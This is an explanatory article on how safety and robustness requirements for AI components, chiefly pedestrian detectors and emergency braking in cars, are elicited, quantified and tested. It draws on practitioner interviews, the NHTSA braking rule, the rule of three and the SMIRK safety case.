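# What practitioners expect of AI in safety and robustness, and how their requirements are gathered

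## From an expectation to a testable criterion

Requirements engineering is the part of software and systems engineering that covers finding out what a system has to do, writing it down, and checking that the finished system does it. When the system contains AI, doctors, insurers, auditors and regulators, as well as engineers, have views on how safe and robust it must be before anyone uses it in their field. Those views mostly start out as expectations that are too vague to test a system against, such as "it must not miss pedestrians".

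A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or how well it must do it. Elicitation is finding out what people need or expect from a system by asking, observing or testing them. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022) lists elicitation as the first step in a process, followed by analysis, specification, validation and management. An acceptance criterion is the condition a measured result must meet to be good enough, for example a minimum accuracy or a maximum failure rate.

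In safety work, a hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian. Operating conditions (engineers say "operational design domain") are the places, weather, users and other circumstances that the designers planned for. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change, by accident or by attack. Safety, which is often confused with robustness, concerns harm, and harm also depends on everything around the AI component. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, simulated a car that combined a learned pedestrian detector with ordinary braking code. In the scenarios that caused trouble, the car hit the child every time. The researchers then changed only the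 braking, so that the car began to slow once the detector's confidence reached 30% and braked fully above 85%. Child collisions fell to 2 in 25 runs, even though the detector was still just as poor at detecting children.

Using a more accurate detector helped less. The researchers tried a larger model, which scored 0.55 instead of 0.47 on a standard accuracy measure, but the car still braked too late at short range. They attributed this to the larger model's slower processing. The model was only 1.6 milliseconds slower, and a car at 50 km/h travels about two centimetres in that time, so the delay is probably not the whole explanation.

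### Making "it must not miss pedestrians" testable

Before anyone can test that sentence, someone has to decide what "it" refers to, what conditions it must work in, what to measure, what threshold to set, and how confident they need to be in the result.

A safety expectation for a car could apply to its pedestrian detector, its emergency brake or the whole car. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example for the detector: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct positions. The choice of level affects how strict the requirement needs to be. Where a separate, conventional component can catch what the learned one misses, the AMLAS guidance allows a less strict requirement for the learned one. A human driver can also count as backup, though people tend to trust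 automation too much.

To specify the conditions, Bennaceur and colleagues use an older scheme by the software researchers Zave and Jackson. It separates the requirement R (what people want to be true in the world), the domain assumptions D (what the designers assume about the surroundings) and the specification S (what the machine does). The goal is to show that D, S ⊨ R, meaning that if the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirement is met. A car can therefore meet its specification and still hit someone if an assumption such as "the pedestrian is visible" is false. Bennaceur and colleagues considered 50% fog to be weather that a car should expect, so the children it failed to detect there counted as failures, but they treated extreme fog as outside the intended conditions. If developers alone decide what the intended conditions are, they can exclude failures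 by narrowing them.

The criterion also needs to define a miss, which might mean one camera frame without a detection, one pedestrian whom the system never detects, or one collision. False alarms matter too, because a car that brakes unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind it. They are hard to count, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary, and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a log which records only "failure", and not the kind of failure, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

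The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, set a testable criterion in its 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The object tested is the whole vehicle. The conditions are a test track in daylight and in darkness, at speeds from 10 to 73 km/h. The rule includes darkness because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The measure is contact with a test mannequin, and the threshold is no contact.

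The "no contact" criterion was disputed in the parallel tests, where the obstacle is another car. Manufacturers and suppliers asked NHTSA to allow low-speed contact, as a UN regulation does. They warned that a no-contact rule would make cars brake too early or for no reason. Safety groups supported the rule. The carmaker FCA objected that even "collide" was unclear, because the soft cover on the target wrinkles and flutters. NHTSA kept the no-contact rule and saw no need to investigate what "collide" means.

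In its own tests, one 2023 model passed every car-to-car condition except the hardest, where it succeeded in two runs out of five. Whether that counts as a pass depends on how many runs the criterion demands and how many must succeed, so the required confidence needs settling too. The rule's future is also unsettled. In *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, Harris, Cheatum and Brown reported in April 2026 that the September 2029 deadline still stood, that an industry lawsuit was on hold, and that the government was drafting a two-year extension.

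### When nobody can write the rule

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule, and a tester can compare the code with a specification. Developers use machine learning mostly where nobody can write the rule, and the standard example is identifying a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but then somebody has to define those parts too. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which taken literally excludes someone in a wheelchair.

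So developers collect examples instead, and these partly serve as the specification. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) concludes that in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples that carry the correct answer, the data can count as the detailed requirements. The white paper therefore holds datasets to the standards of a written specification, including correctness, consistency and completeness. For example, a dataset with too few examples of children would be an incomplete specification.

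The braking simulation supports this. When Bennaceur and colleagues trained the detector further on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians, collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to zero in normal weather. Fifty examples made almost no difference. Anyone writing a data requirement in advance needs to know how many examples are enough, and the experiment shows this only for one detector and one simulator.

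For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each, two in research and two in industry (one working on cars, one in finance). The interviewee who worked on cars insisted that a project needs a specified evaluation metric to succeed, and added that customers do not understand the metrics. Another explained how a badly chosen metric misleads. If 10% of the entries in a dataset are errors, a program that always answers "no error" is 90% accurate but finds none of them. A pedestrian detector that never reports anyone would have even higher accuracy on a mostly empty road.

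The interviewees suggested "lift" as one remedy, meaning the factor by which a model outperforms random choice. If women between 20 and 40 make up 15% of a population, and 60% of the people a model picks out belong to that group, the lift is 4. Customers can understand that more easily than the 60% alone. The interviewee in finance also said that customers usually preferred a less accurate model whose results could be explained.

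Vogelsang and Borg partly disagreed with their interviewees about data. They wanted requirements for training data to be specified and validated, as they are for code. The interviewee from the car industry thought this hopeless ("You could try, but it won't help") because requirements wouldn't change the data. But the same person described models that looked good in development and were useless in service, because staff had entered data in the way their employer's incentive system rewarded. A requirement on how the client collects data might have revealed this problem.

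Four interviews are too few to show how common these troubles are, and Vogelsang and Borg still wanted to hear from engineers of safety-critical systems. But when Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues reviewed 126 papers in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (2024), they found that specification, the central complaint in the interviews, was still among the most prevalent challenges.

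### Ways of finding out what people require

Interviews are a good way to find requirements that nobody wrote down. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) followed an AI system that sorts citizens' proposals on a Brazilian government platform. They counted as a requirement any condition the system had to meet for people to accept, integrate or use it, whether or not it was documented. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 project documents, but the project team had formally recorded only 38 of them. Interviews with six participants then added 14 requirements and 7 criteria. One participant had expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that nobody had defined what that would be.

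Interviews can also miss requirements, because people often do not know what they want until they see a result. A government official in the Brazilian study looked at a table of classified proposals and asked, "But do they only accept one tag?" Prototypes help by giving people a result to look at. The interviewer's presence can also shape the answers. Vogelsang and Borg list this as a weakness of their own study, and in the Brazilian study the interviewer was an engineer on the project.

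Researchers can use surveys to ask many people the same questions and learn how common a view is and whether professions differ. For example, they have asked clinicians how accurate a diagnostic AI must be. But they cannot easily follow up on a puzzling survey answer, and a respondent who writes "95%" may be thinking of a different measure from the one in the question.

Workshops bring the parties together and expose disagreements that separate interviews would leave hidden. According to the coordinator of the Brazilian project, two of the AI functions became clear products only at a workshop almost two years in. The risk is that senior or talkative participants settle the matter and their view is recorded as a consensus.

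Structured hazard analysis starts from harm and works back to the system. Under ISO 26262, the basic functional-safety standard for road vehicles, a team rates each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises (exposure) and whether people could still avert the harm (controllability). As Salako and Muhammad explain, the rating determines how rigorous development and checking must be. The method finds dangers that no user would think to mention, but only those the team can imagine. ISO 26262 also concentrates on malfunctions. A detector may miss a child without malfunctioning, because it performs too poorly, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases.

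In a stated-choice experiment, people choose between hypothetical systems, such as one with fewer misses and one with fewer false alarms. An analyst can use many such choices to estimate how many false alarms someone would accept to avoid one miss. Few people could give this number if asked directly. But the choices have no consequences, so people may decide differently when a real patient or delay is involved.

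Experiments on human performance measure how well people do the task themselves, instead of collecting their opinions. For instance, they can measure how blurred an image can get before people stop recognising what is in it. The result is a human benchmark, a level of performance against which to judge the AI. This gives a defensible number, but it doesn't settle whether the human level is good enough or whether the public will expect more of a machine.

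In a public consultation, a regulator publishes a draft and anyone may respond. NHTSA received more than 1,000 comments on its braking rule. It had assumed that new software would be enough, but some of the comments led it to add the cost of a second sensor for 5% of vehicles. Respondents are self-selected and often have money at stake, so a tally of comments is a poor measure of public opinion.

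### How much evidence a threshold demands

A threshold for the failure rate determines how many failure-free trials are needed to demonstrate it. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. Then n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

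*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked, which applies equally to a test fleet.

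A developer can also use the rule to work out how long a test must be. A claim of at most one failure in a million miles needs three million miles without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover that in about seven weeks. Some car engineers work with a goal of one failure in a billion hours, which needs three billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years for one car, or 3,400 years for a hundred. A single failure during the test raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so the million-mile claim would then need 4.7 million miles.

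Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, quoted their result that demonstrating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million failure-free miles, or 12.5 years for the same hundred cars. This distance is 3 divided by the target rate, consistent with the rule. That death rate is roughly the human one on US roads, and some people want automated cars to be safer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) mentions goals two or three orders of magnitude better than the average human driver, and demonstrating an improvement of two orders would take 27.5 billion failure-free miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of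 safety.

The same calculation applies to small tests. If we treat the 25 simulated runs with the improved braking as independent trials, 2 collisions are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 23%.

Assuming independence is generous, because a camera system that checks for the same pedestrian many times a second is not running separate trials. Salako and Muhammad accept that the assumption is at best approximate for successive decisions by driving software. Their model also requires stable conditions, which in their example include the road type, speed range and software version. Strictly, a software update therefore restarts the count of miles, unless the developer can argue that the earlier miles still apply.

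*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were worse than the bound, a test of that length would be free of failures at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior, a statement of how likely the various failure rates seemed before the test. Simulations, checks on the safety subsystems and the history of similar systems can inform the prior, and strong evidence from them reduces the road miles needed. Assessors can rarely justify one complete prior, so the conservative version of the method considers all the priors that fit the evidence and uses the one least favourable to the system.

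## Car perception engineers and the requirements they struggle to write

Test driving alone cannot show that a car collides less than once in a billion hours, so engineers break such a goal into requirements for the car's parts. Writing these requirements is especially hard for the perception system, which works out what is around the car. It takes data from cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It uses machine-learning models and conventional signal processing to find lanes, signs and other road users, and to predict where the road users will go. Other software then decides whether to brake or steer.

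Perception models learn from recordings that people have labelled, for instance by drawing a box around each pedestrian. Functions such as emergency braking then depend on the models' output. The recordings, labels, models and functions may each need their own requirements.

### Who the researchers asked

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. They held seven interviews, most with small groups, and used a diagram of the chain to start the discussion. The interviewees included product owners, test engineers, machine-learning engineers and a safety engineer. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) is a companion paper that draws on the same interviews and covers data, labelling and suppliers.

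Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model while it is in use. The interviewees came mainly from the car and telecoms industries, and two were academics who had worked in industry.

*Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026), the most recent of the three studies, draws on 16 interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers from March to June 2025. Saeeda and Abraham count 13 companies but name only 11 in their list of interviewees.

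The samples are small, come mostly from the Swedish car industry, and overlap. Research groups in Gothenburg ran all three studies. Employees of Zenseact and Kognic co-wrote the first, and people from both firms were interviewed for the third. Agreement among the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones. The companion paper argues that Swedish carmakers are representative because they are, or belong to, international groups. That makes shared standards likely, but it doesn't show that American or Chinese developers work the same way.

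The interviewees also build or study these systems, and nobody asked drivers or pedestrians what failure rate they would accept. In the first study, the interviewees couldn't give their actual target levels because of confidentiality, so the study shows how engineers think about thresholds but not which ones they use.

### From one collision in a billion hours to a box around a pedestrian

One interviewee in Habibullah and colleagues' study described the traditional method. Engineers start with a top-level requirement, such as that the car should not collide with an object more than once in a billion hours. They then outline the functions the system needs, such as detecting, predicting and braking, write a requirement for each, and keep refining until they reach actual components.

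Customers often supply requirements that are even harder to use. One interviewee in the companion paper by Heyn and colleagues gets requests to "never miss a single pedestrian, ever", and breaks them down until each component has a requirement it can meet.

Redundancy allows each sensor and algorithm to be less than perfect, because others can detect a pedestrian that it misses. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if one pedestrian in 10,000 is hidden from both, behind a parked van for instance, the combined system will miss at least one in 10,000. Engineers can therefore justify relaxing the requirements on each part only to the extent that they have evidence the parts fail independently.

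The method stops working further down the chain. According to one interviewee, engineers can work out roughly what accuracy a function needs, but not how precisely the labellers must draw their boxes, because that depends on how the software works. The developers then have to translate the requirement again, and parts of it get lost. Another interviewee works on image quality, where a sharpness requirement can be measurable but still a poor guide to how well the model will perform.

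Engineers were also unsure what level of performance the model itself should reach. One asked whether 100% recall with 50% precision would be good enough. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. A detector with these scores would miss no pedestrians, but half its reports would be false alarms. Engineers can't judge whether that is tolerable from the detector alone, because it depends on what the braking software does with a false report.

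Safety standards gave the engineers little help. An interviewee in the monitor study by Heyn and colleagues pointed out that ISO 26262 gives hardware designers guidance on acceptable faults per hour, but for software it prescribes a development process and gives no failure rates. Five of the ten interviewees said the standards their companies used lacked suitable guidance for machine learning.

Two people in the first study had received requirements from clients that were clear and exact but still impossible to meet. One explained that the client would ask for a certain labelling accuracy and then send data on which nobody could reach it.

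### When is a set of scenarios complete?

Engineers rely heavily on scenarios to specify what the system must handle. A scenario describes a specific path and conditions for the car, such as driving past a school at dusk while a child steps into the road. Engineers struggle to know when they have enough scenarios. One interviewee of Habibullah and colleagues gave the example of child pedestrians. A team has to decide whether to divide up the possibilities by the child's size in the image, the surroundings, or something else, and then judge whether it has covered enough variety of children, not just enough children. Ten characteristics with five values each give almost ten million combinations, so the team can test only a sample, and someone has to decide which combinations matter.

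Interviewees in the monitor study had the same problem with training data. One team had a requirement to collect data in varying weather but didn't know what that meant. Another interviewee wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Six of the ten said requirements on variety or criteria for completeness were missing. Some teams selected data by habits they had never properly documented.

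Rare cases are the hardest to cover because a dataset that mirrors ordinary traffic contains very few of them. One team had to make a special effort even to find images with animals in them. Engineers can simulate rare cases, but a realistic simulation needs real measurements, and they cannot safely collect many measurements of near-collisions. One interviewee thought that each car must outperform a human driver even in situations that no one could predict, and did not expect neural networks to manage it. This requirement also doesn't work well as an acceptance criterion, because engineers cannot write tests for situations they have not thought of.

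A test set with good coverage can still give misleading scores if the training data contains nearly the same images. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten practitioners at one carmaker about this problem for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if one goes into the training data and the next into the test data, the score rises although the detector has not improved. Repeated drives along the same route have a similar effect.

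The machine-learning engineers saw data leakage as a problem of splitting the data properly, while designers and verification engineers thought more about whether the data represented the right scenarios. That contrast is tentative because there were only two designers and two verification engineers. But a criterion such as "95% accuracy on the test set" needs both a statement of what the test set must contain and a rule that keeps near-copies of test data out of training.

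### Noticing that the car has left its operating conditions

A car that is allowed to drive itself only on dry motorways has to detect when it starts to rain. Engineers therefore also need requirements for this detection, including what the car should identify and how accurately. About two thirds of the interviewees in the first study brought up operating conditions, and several mentioned this problem.

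The operating conditions are often unsettled when development starts. An interviewee in the companion paper explained that the team finds events that trigger hazardous behaviour, then changes the function or limits where it may operate, and repeats this until the remaining triggers are acceptable. The final operating conditions are partly a list of what the system cannot handle. This is sensible engineering, but the car has to recognise every condition the team excludes. If the team excludes heavy rain, for example, the car must be able to tell it from light rain.

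A runtime monitor could do this job, for example by raising an alarm when camera images become too dark. But five of the ten interviewees in the monitor study by Heyn and colleagues had trouble defining what a monitor should measure. Many models give a confidence score with each detection, but the interviewees did not know how reliably a high score indicated a correct detection.

Monitors also use computing power, which is scarce in a car, and they can make detection worse. If a monitor has to confirm every detection, it will reject some real pedestrians along with the false alarms. If a model finds 98% of pedestrians and the monitor confirms 98% of those, the system finds only 96%. Teams commonly rest the whole safety argument on the monitor because the standards do not suit the model. One interviewee objected to this, saying that safety should come from the model and the monitor together.

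### Labellers who disagree

An interviewee in the companion paper by Heyn and colleagues had seen hundreds of labellers interpret the same instructions differently, so the same type of object was given different classes in different images. The interviewee considered this a bigger problem than a box being two pixels off, which customers tend to worry about. At a workshop with 25 people from the industry, consistency ranked first among the labelling problems and pixel precision got no votes. The ranking itself is weak evidence, because consistency got about five of the 31 votes and correctness about four.

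Some disagreements over labelling have no obvious answer, such as which lane a car is in while it changes lanes, whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, or how much of a person counts as visible when labellers are told to mark only the visible parts. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports many such examples from 19 interviews, held between September 2024 and February 2025 with people from six companies and four research organisations. Poor coverage of rare cases came up in 16 of the 19. Longer instructions don't easily solve this, since guidelines often run to more than 140 pages already, and one interviewee found that every attempt to define rare cases uncovered more exceptions.

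Companies can measure how consistently labellers agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two labellers agree on 90% of objects and would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5. But labellers can agree and still be wrong, and ambiguous images often have no definitive answer to check their labels against.

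Limited money and time make labelling errors worse. Interviewees described labelling as low-paid work with high staff turnover, and said that labellers skipped rare cases to meet quotas. One company cut its manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%. Another interviewee estimated that fixing labelling errors costs three times as much as labelling properly in the first place. These are individual recollections, but they show that a labelling requirement needs a budget for checking that it is met.

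In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) propose a fixed form for labelling rules. Each rule specifies the event and setting it applies to, what the labeller must do, and the constraint on that action, along with a reason and an acceptance criterion. For example, when a pedestrian's lower half is hidden, the labeller must draw the box around the full estimated body, including the feet, because the software needs the point where the person touches the ground to predict their path.

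The worked example is an emergency brake for city driving. The labels must include more than 99% of road users and distinguish pedestrians from riders with more than 95% precision. At least 5% of the road users must be children, and a quality team checks 10% of the delivered material every week.

These are the most concrete criteria in this group of studies, but the researchers devised them as an illustration. They evaluated the method by matching it against 18 known types of labelling error and have not yet tried it in a working labelling project. The weekly check would also provide only weak evidence about small groups such as children. By the rule of three, a checker who examines 300 road users and finds none missing can be 95% confident that the labels miss at most about 1% of road users. But if 5% of the 300 are children, the checker has seen only 15 children, and the labels could still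 miss about 18% of children.

### Finding the requirement by testing

Since so much is unknown at the start, many engineers begin with a rough requirement and refine it. They build a first version, run it through scenarios in simulation or on the road, and decide whether it behaves as they want. The results also guide data collection. One interviewee's team records and labels data, trains the model, and checks its accuracy for each class of object. If accuracy is low for one class, they ask for more examples of it and train again. Another interviewee described doing the same for conditions such as night or snow.

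The engineers Habibullah and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what this means for the traditional method. One thought it necessary to connect the top-level requirements to measurable requirements on perception. Another argued that requirements on the function could stay the same for 100 years while the underlying technology changed. A third rejected the classical approach because it was "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". A fourth said the traditional method still suits the conventional parts of the car, but that the driving software has only high-level measures of qualities such as safety and comfort.

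The sceptics are right that nobody can derive a model's behaviour in advance, because the team learns what the model does only after training it. But the team still needs a top-level goal that stays fixed whatever the test results are. Scenario testing alone gives no criterion for when to stop, and a team that writes its requirements after seeing the results may simply describe what the system already does. The team also needs fresh scenarios for the final test, because reusing the ones it tuned the system on would repeat the leakage problem at the level of the whole car.

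Teams can judge results differently even when they use the same scenarios. In the 2025 interviews by Saeeda and Abraham, a solution architect described calculating accuracy in every scenario and taking the worst result. A machine-learning engineer mainly wanted any decline to be justified by a possibly more important improvement elsewhere. Suppose an update improves detection by day but slightly worsens it at night, when it was already weakest. The update would fail under the architect's rule but might pass under the engineer's. The engineer's rule is more practical for frequent releases, but someone must decide in advance which losses no improvement can justify.

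### Requirements debt

Refinement only works if the written requirements keep up with the system. Software engineers use "technical debt" to mean shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Requirements debt is the part of this debt that builds up when requirements are incomplete, ambiguous or out of date. Saeeda and Abraham describe several ways this happens in perception systems.

The most direct way for requirements to become outdated is a model update. After retraining, the same car with the same hardware can behave differently, while the documents still contain the old accuracy thresholds and limits on uncertainty. The team also has to repeat its tests, and a backlog forms if updates come faster than the team can test them. New abilities can also make requirements outdated. When a system that only detected pedestrians starts to predict their movements, it needs a requirement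 for how far ahead and how accurately it must predict. Engineers may take this requirement for granted and never write it down.

A new sensor changes the resolution, range or field of view that the old requirements were based on. The software that combines the sensors' data then needs recalibration, and if the team postpones this, the inputs no longer match what the software was calibrated for. A small change in a lidar's precision can affect requirements at several levels.

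Test rules also change. An engineering manager recalled that at first there was only Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, and that the tests are now being adjusted for each country. A manufacturer then has to keep several versions of its criteria. When it changes a model shared by all its markets, it has to work out which versions the change affects.

Saeeda and Abraham present stronger evidence of change than of debt. They report that interviewees described postponed testing and gaps in documentation, but most of the published quotations show only that software, sensors or rules are changing. One example relies on an interviewee's expectation that computing will move "into quantum in the future". The study does not measure how many requirements were out of date at any company, or whether an outdated one ever led to an unsafe release.

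Saeeda and Abraham recommend a debt register, a list of the tests a team still has to repeat and the rules it does not yet meet. They also want each requirement linked to the versions of the data and model it applies to. Labelling teams need these links too. One person interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues could not trace which version of the labels had caused which problem. Abraham (2025) reports in *Methodologies to better handle the evolving requirements of autonomous vehicle perception systems* that companies respond to changing requirements mainly with agile development, which works in short cycles, or with mixtures of agile and traditional methods. Short cycles let a team correct a requirement sooner but also produce more versions to check, so they reduce the debt only if the team updates the requirements and repeats the tests in every cycle.

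## A pedestrian emergency brake: from hazard to numerical thresholds

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its developers published every threshold it had to meet, which the interviewed car engineers could not do because of confidentiality. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team from the Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and four engineering firms built the system and argued that its pedestrian detector was safe. The team also released the code, the test reports and 185 GB of images, and warned against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

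SMIRK combines a radar with a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. The network is YOLOv5s, a small, fast version of a popular object detector. If it finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a few simple rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in midair. The team calls these checks the safety cage. SMIRK brakes only if the image passes them, and always at full power.

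### Building a safety case with AMLAS

The team followed AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. Scoping. The developers describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must help to meet.
2. Requirements. They translate these into requirements that they can measure on a model, covering at least performance and robustness. Experts or simulations then check that the translation keeps the original intent.
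3. Data. They write requirements for the data and produce three separate datasets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for the final verification.
4. Learning. They train candidate models, test them, choose one and record their reasons.
5. Verification. People who did not develop the model test it on data that the developers have not seen. This data should concentrate on difficult but realistic cases, because the aim is to find the model's breaking point.
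6. Deployment. The developers put the model into the complete system, test it there and plan how to monitor it in use.

Each stage ends with a written argument that links claims to evidence, and together the six arguments form the safety case. SMIRK's safety case has 34 documents, datasets and other items, although the system only has to handle one pedestrian on an empty road. After a failed test, the developers can return to any earlier stage and collect more data, train again or reconsider the requirement. Readers of a safety case therefore need to know whether a threshold changed after testing.

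Developers using AMLAS have to supply the acceptable level of risk as an input. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists three usual sources for it: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of people such as experts and users. SMIRK's developers mostly took their numbers from earlier research papers.

### Two hazards and one requirement

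Representatives of all the organisations analysed the hazards in a workshop and found two. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake when no pedestrian is in the way, which they called ghost braking. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high but thought the driver could usually control the situation by braking. They rated the severity of ghost braking as high, since it can also kill, and its controllability as very low, because the driver cannot counteract it.

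The controllability rating for missed pedestrians is optimistic. An emergency brake is most useful when the driver has not noticed the pedestrian, and such a driver is unlikely to brake in time if the system also misses the pedestrian.

The system's single safety requirement covers both hazards by stating that SMIRK must brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The team split this into two requirements for the pedestrian detector. It must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. The four-second figure came from an earlier research system with the same architecture, and the team checked it against braking distances. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in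 most of the thresholds.

The requirement about training data differs slightly from "do not brake for anything else", and the difference mattered in the tests. A life-size cardboard figure might closely resemble the training data, while a real pedestrian in unusual clothes might look quite unlike it.

### Where the thresholds came from

The team set six numerical criteria, all for objects that the radar expects the car to hit within four seconds:

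- Detections: the detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
- Misses: it must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- False detections: there must be no more than 0.1% per image, or one in 1,000 images, within 80 metres.
- Repeated misses: in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.
- Position: it must locate pedestrians within 80 metres to within 50 cm.
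- Speed: it must process at least 10 images per second. The team judged that a faster reaction would hardly shorten the total braking distance.

The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, which gives no derivation for it. Borg and colleagues say they validated the figure in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. These checks show that SMIRK could reach 93%, but not that 93% is safe. An earlier study by some of the same researchers inspired the limits on misses and false detections.

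Several of the other criteria come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), in which researchers from Bosch and the University of York considered a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They allowed one missed image in five because the car's computer might be unable to identify every object in every image, and because the next component ignored changes lasting only one image. They chose 50 cm because they judged it left a sufficient safety margin.

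Not all of these reasons apply to SMIRK. The camera in the crossing study took 30 images per second, so five images covered a sixth of a second. SMIRK's camera takes 10 per second, so five images cover half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues also left out the requirement not to stop unnecessarily, so their study had no limit on false alarms that SMIRK could reuse.

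Their reason for requiring detection at 50 metres is also incomplete. They assumed that a car at 60 km/h loses about 20 km/h per second when it brakes comfortably on a damp road, and concluded that it needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and covers only 25 metres while braking. The other 25 metres could be a margin for noticing the pedestrian and deciding to brake, but the paper does not say so.

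None of these derivations starts from the number of injuries people would tolerate. A later account of AMLAS by the York group, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), comes closer, with a derivation for a stop-sign detector. The developers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then estimate how many signs the car will pass in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Finally, they use the camera's image rate and the way the software combines successive images to calculate how many images of each sign the detector must get right.

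The example ends with a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of images within 80 metres, with false detections in fewer than 1% of images. But Paterson and colleagues give no figures for the steps in between, so a reader cannot check that the 95% follows from them. The 1% limit also relies heavily on the software that combines the images, because at 10 images per second the limit would allow a false stop sign every 10 seconds on average.

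### Operating conditions, robustness and data

The team chose ideal operating conditions so that they could complete the safety case. SMIRK drives on single-lane asphalt roads through open green fields, on clear days with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

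Within these conditions, the robustness requirements cover pedestrians up to 50 metres away. The detector must work in every situation the conditions allow, and must recognise people in any upright pose, whatever their size or appearance. The team based the pose requirement on an AMLAS example that covers every pose, but SMIRK's version covers only upright ones, so someone lying on the road is outside its scope. Reviewers from the partner organisations added size and appearance when they inspected the draft. These requirements have no thresholds of their own, so it is unclear whether the 7% limit applies to each type of pedestrian or only to all pedestrians together.

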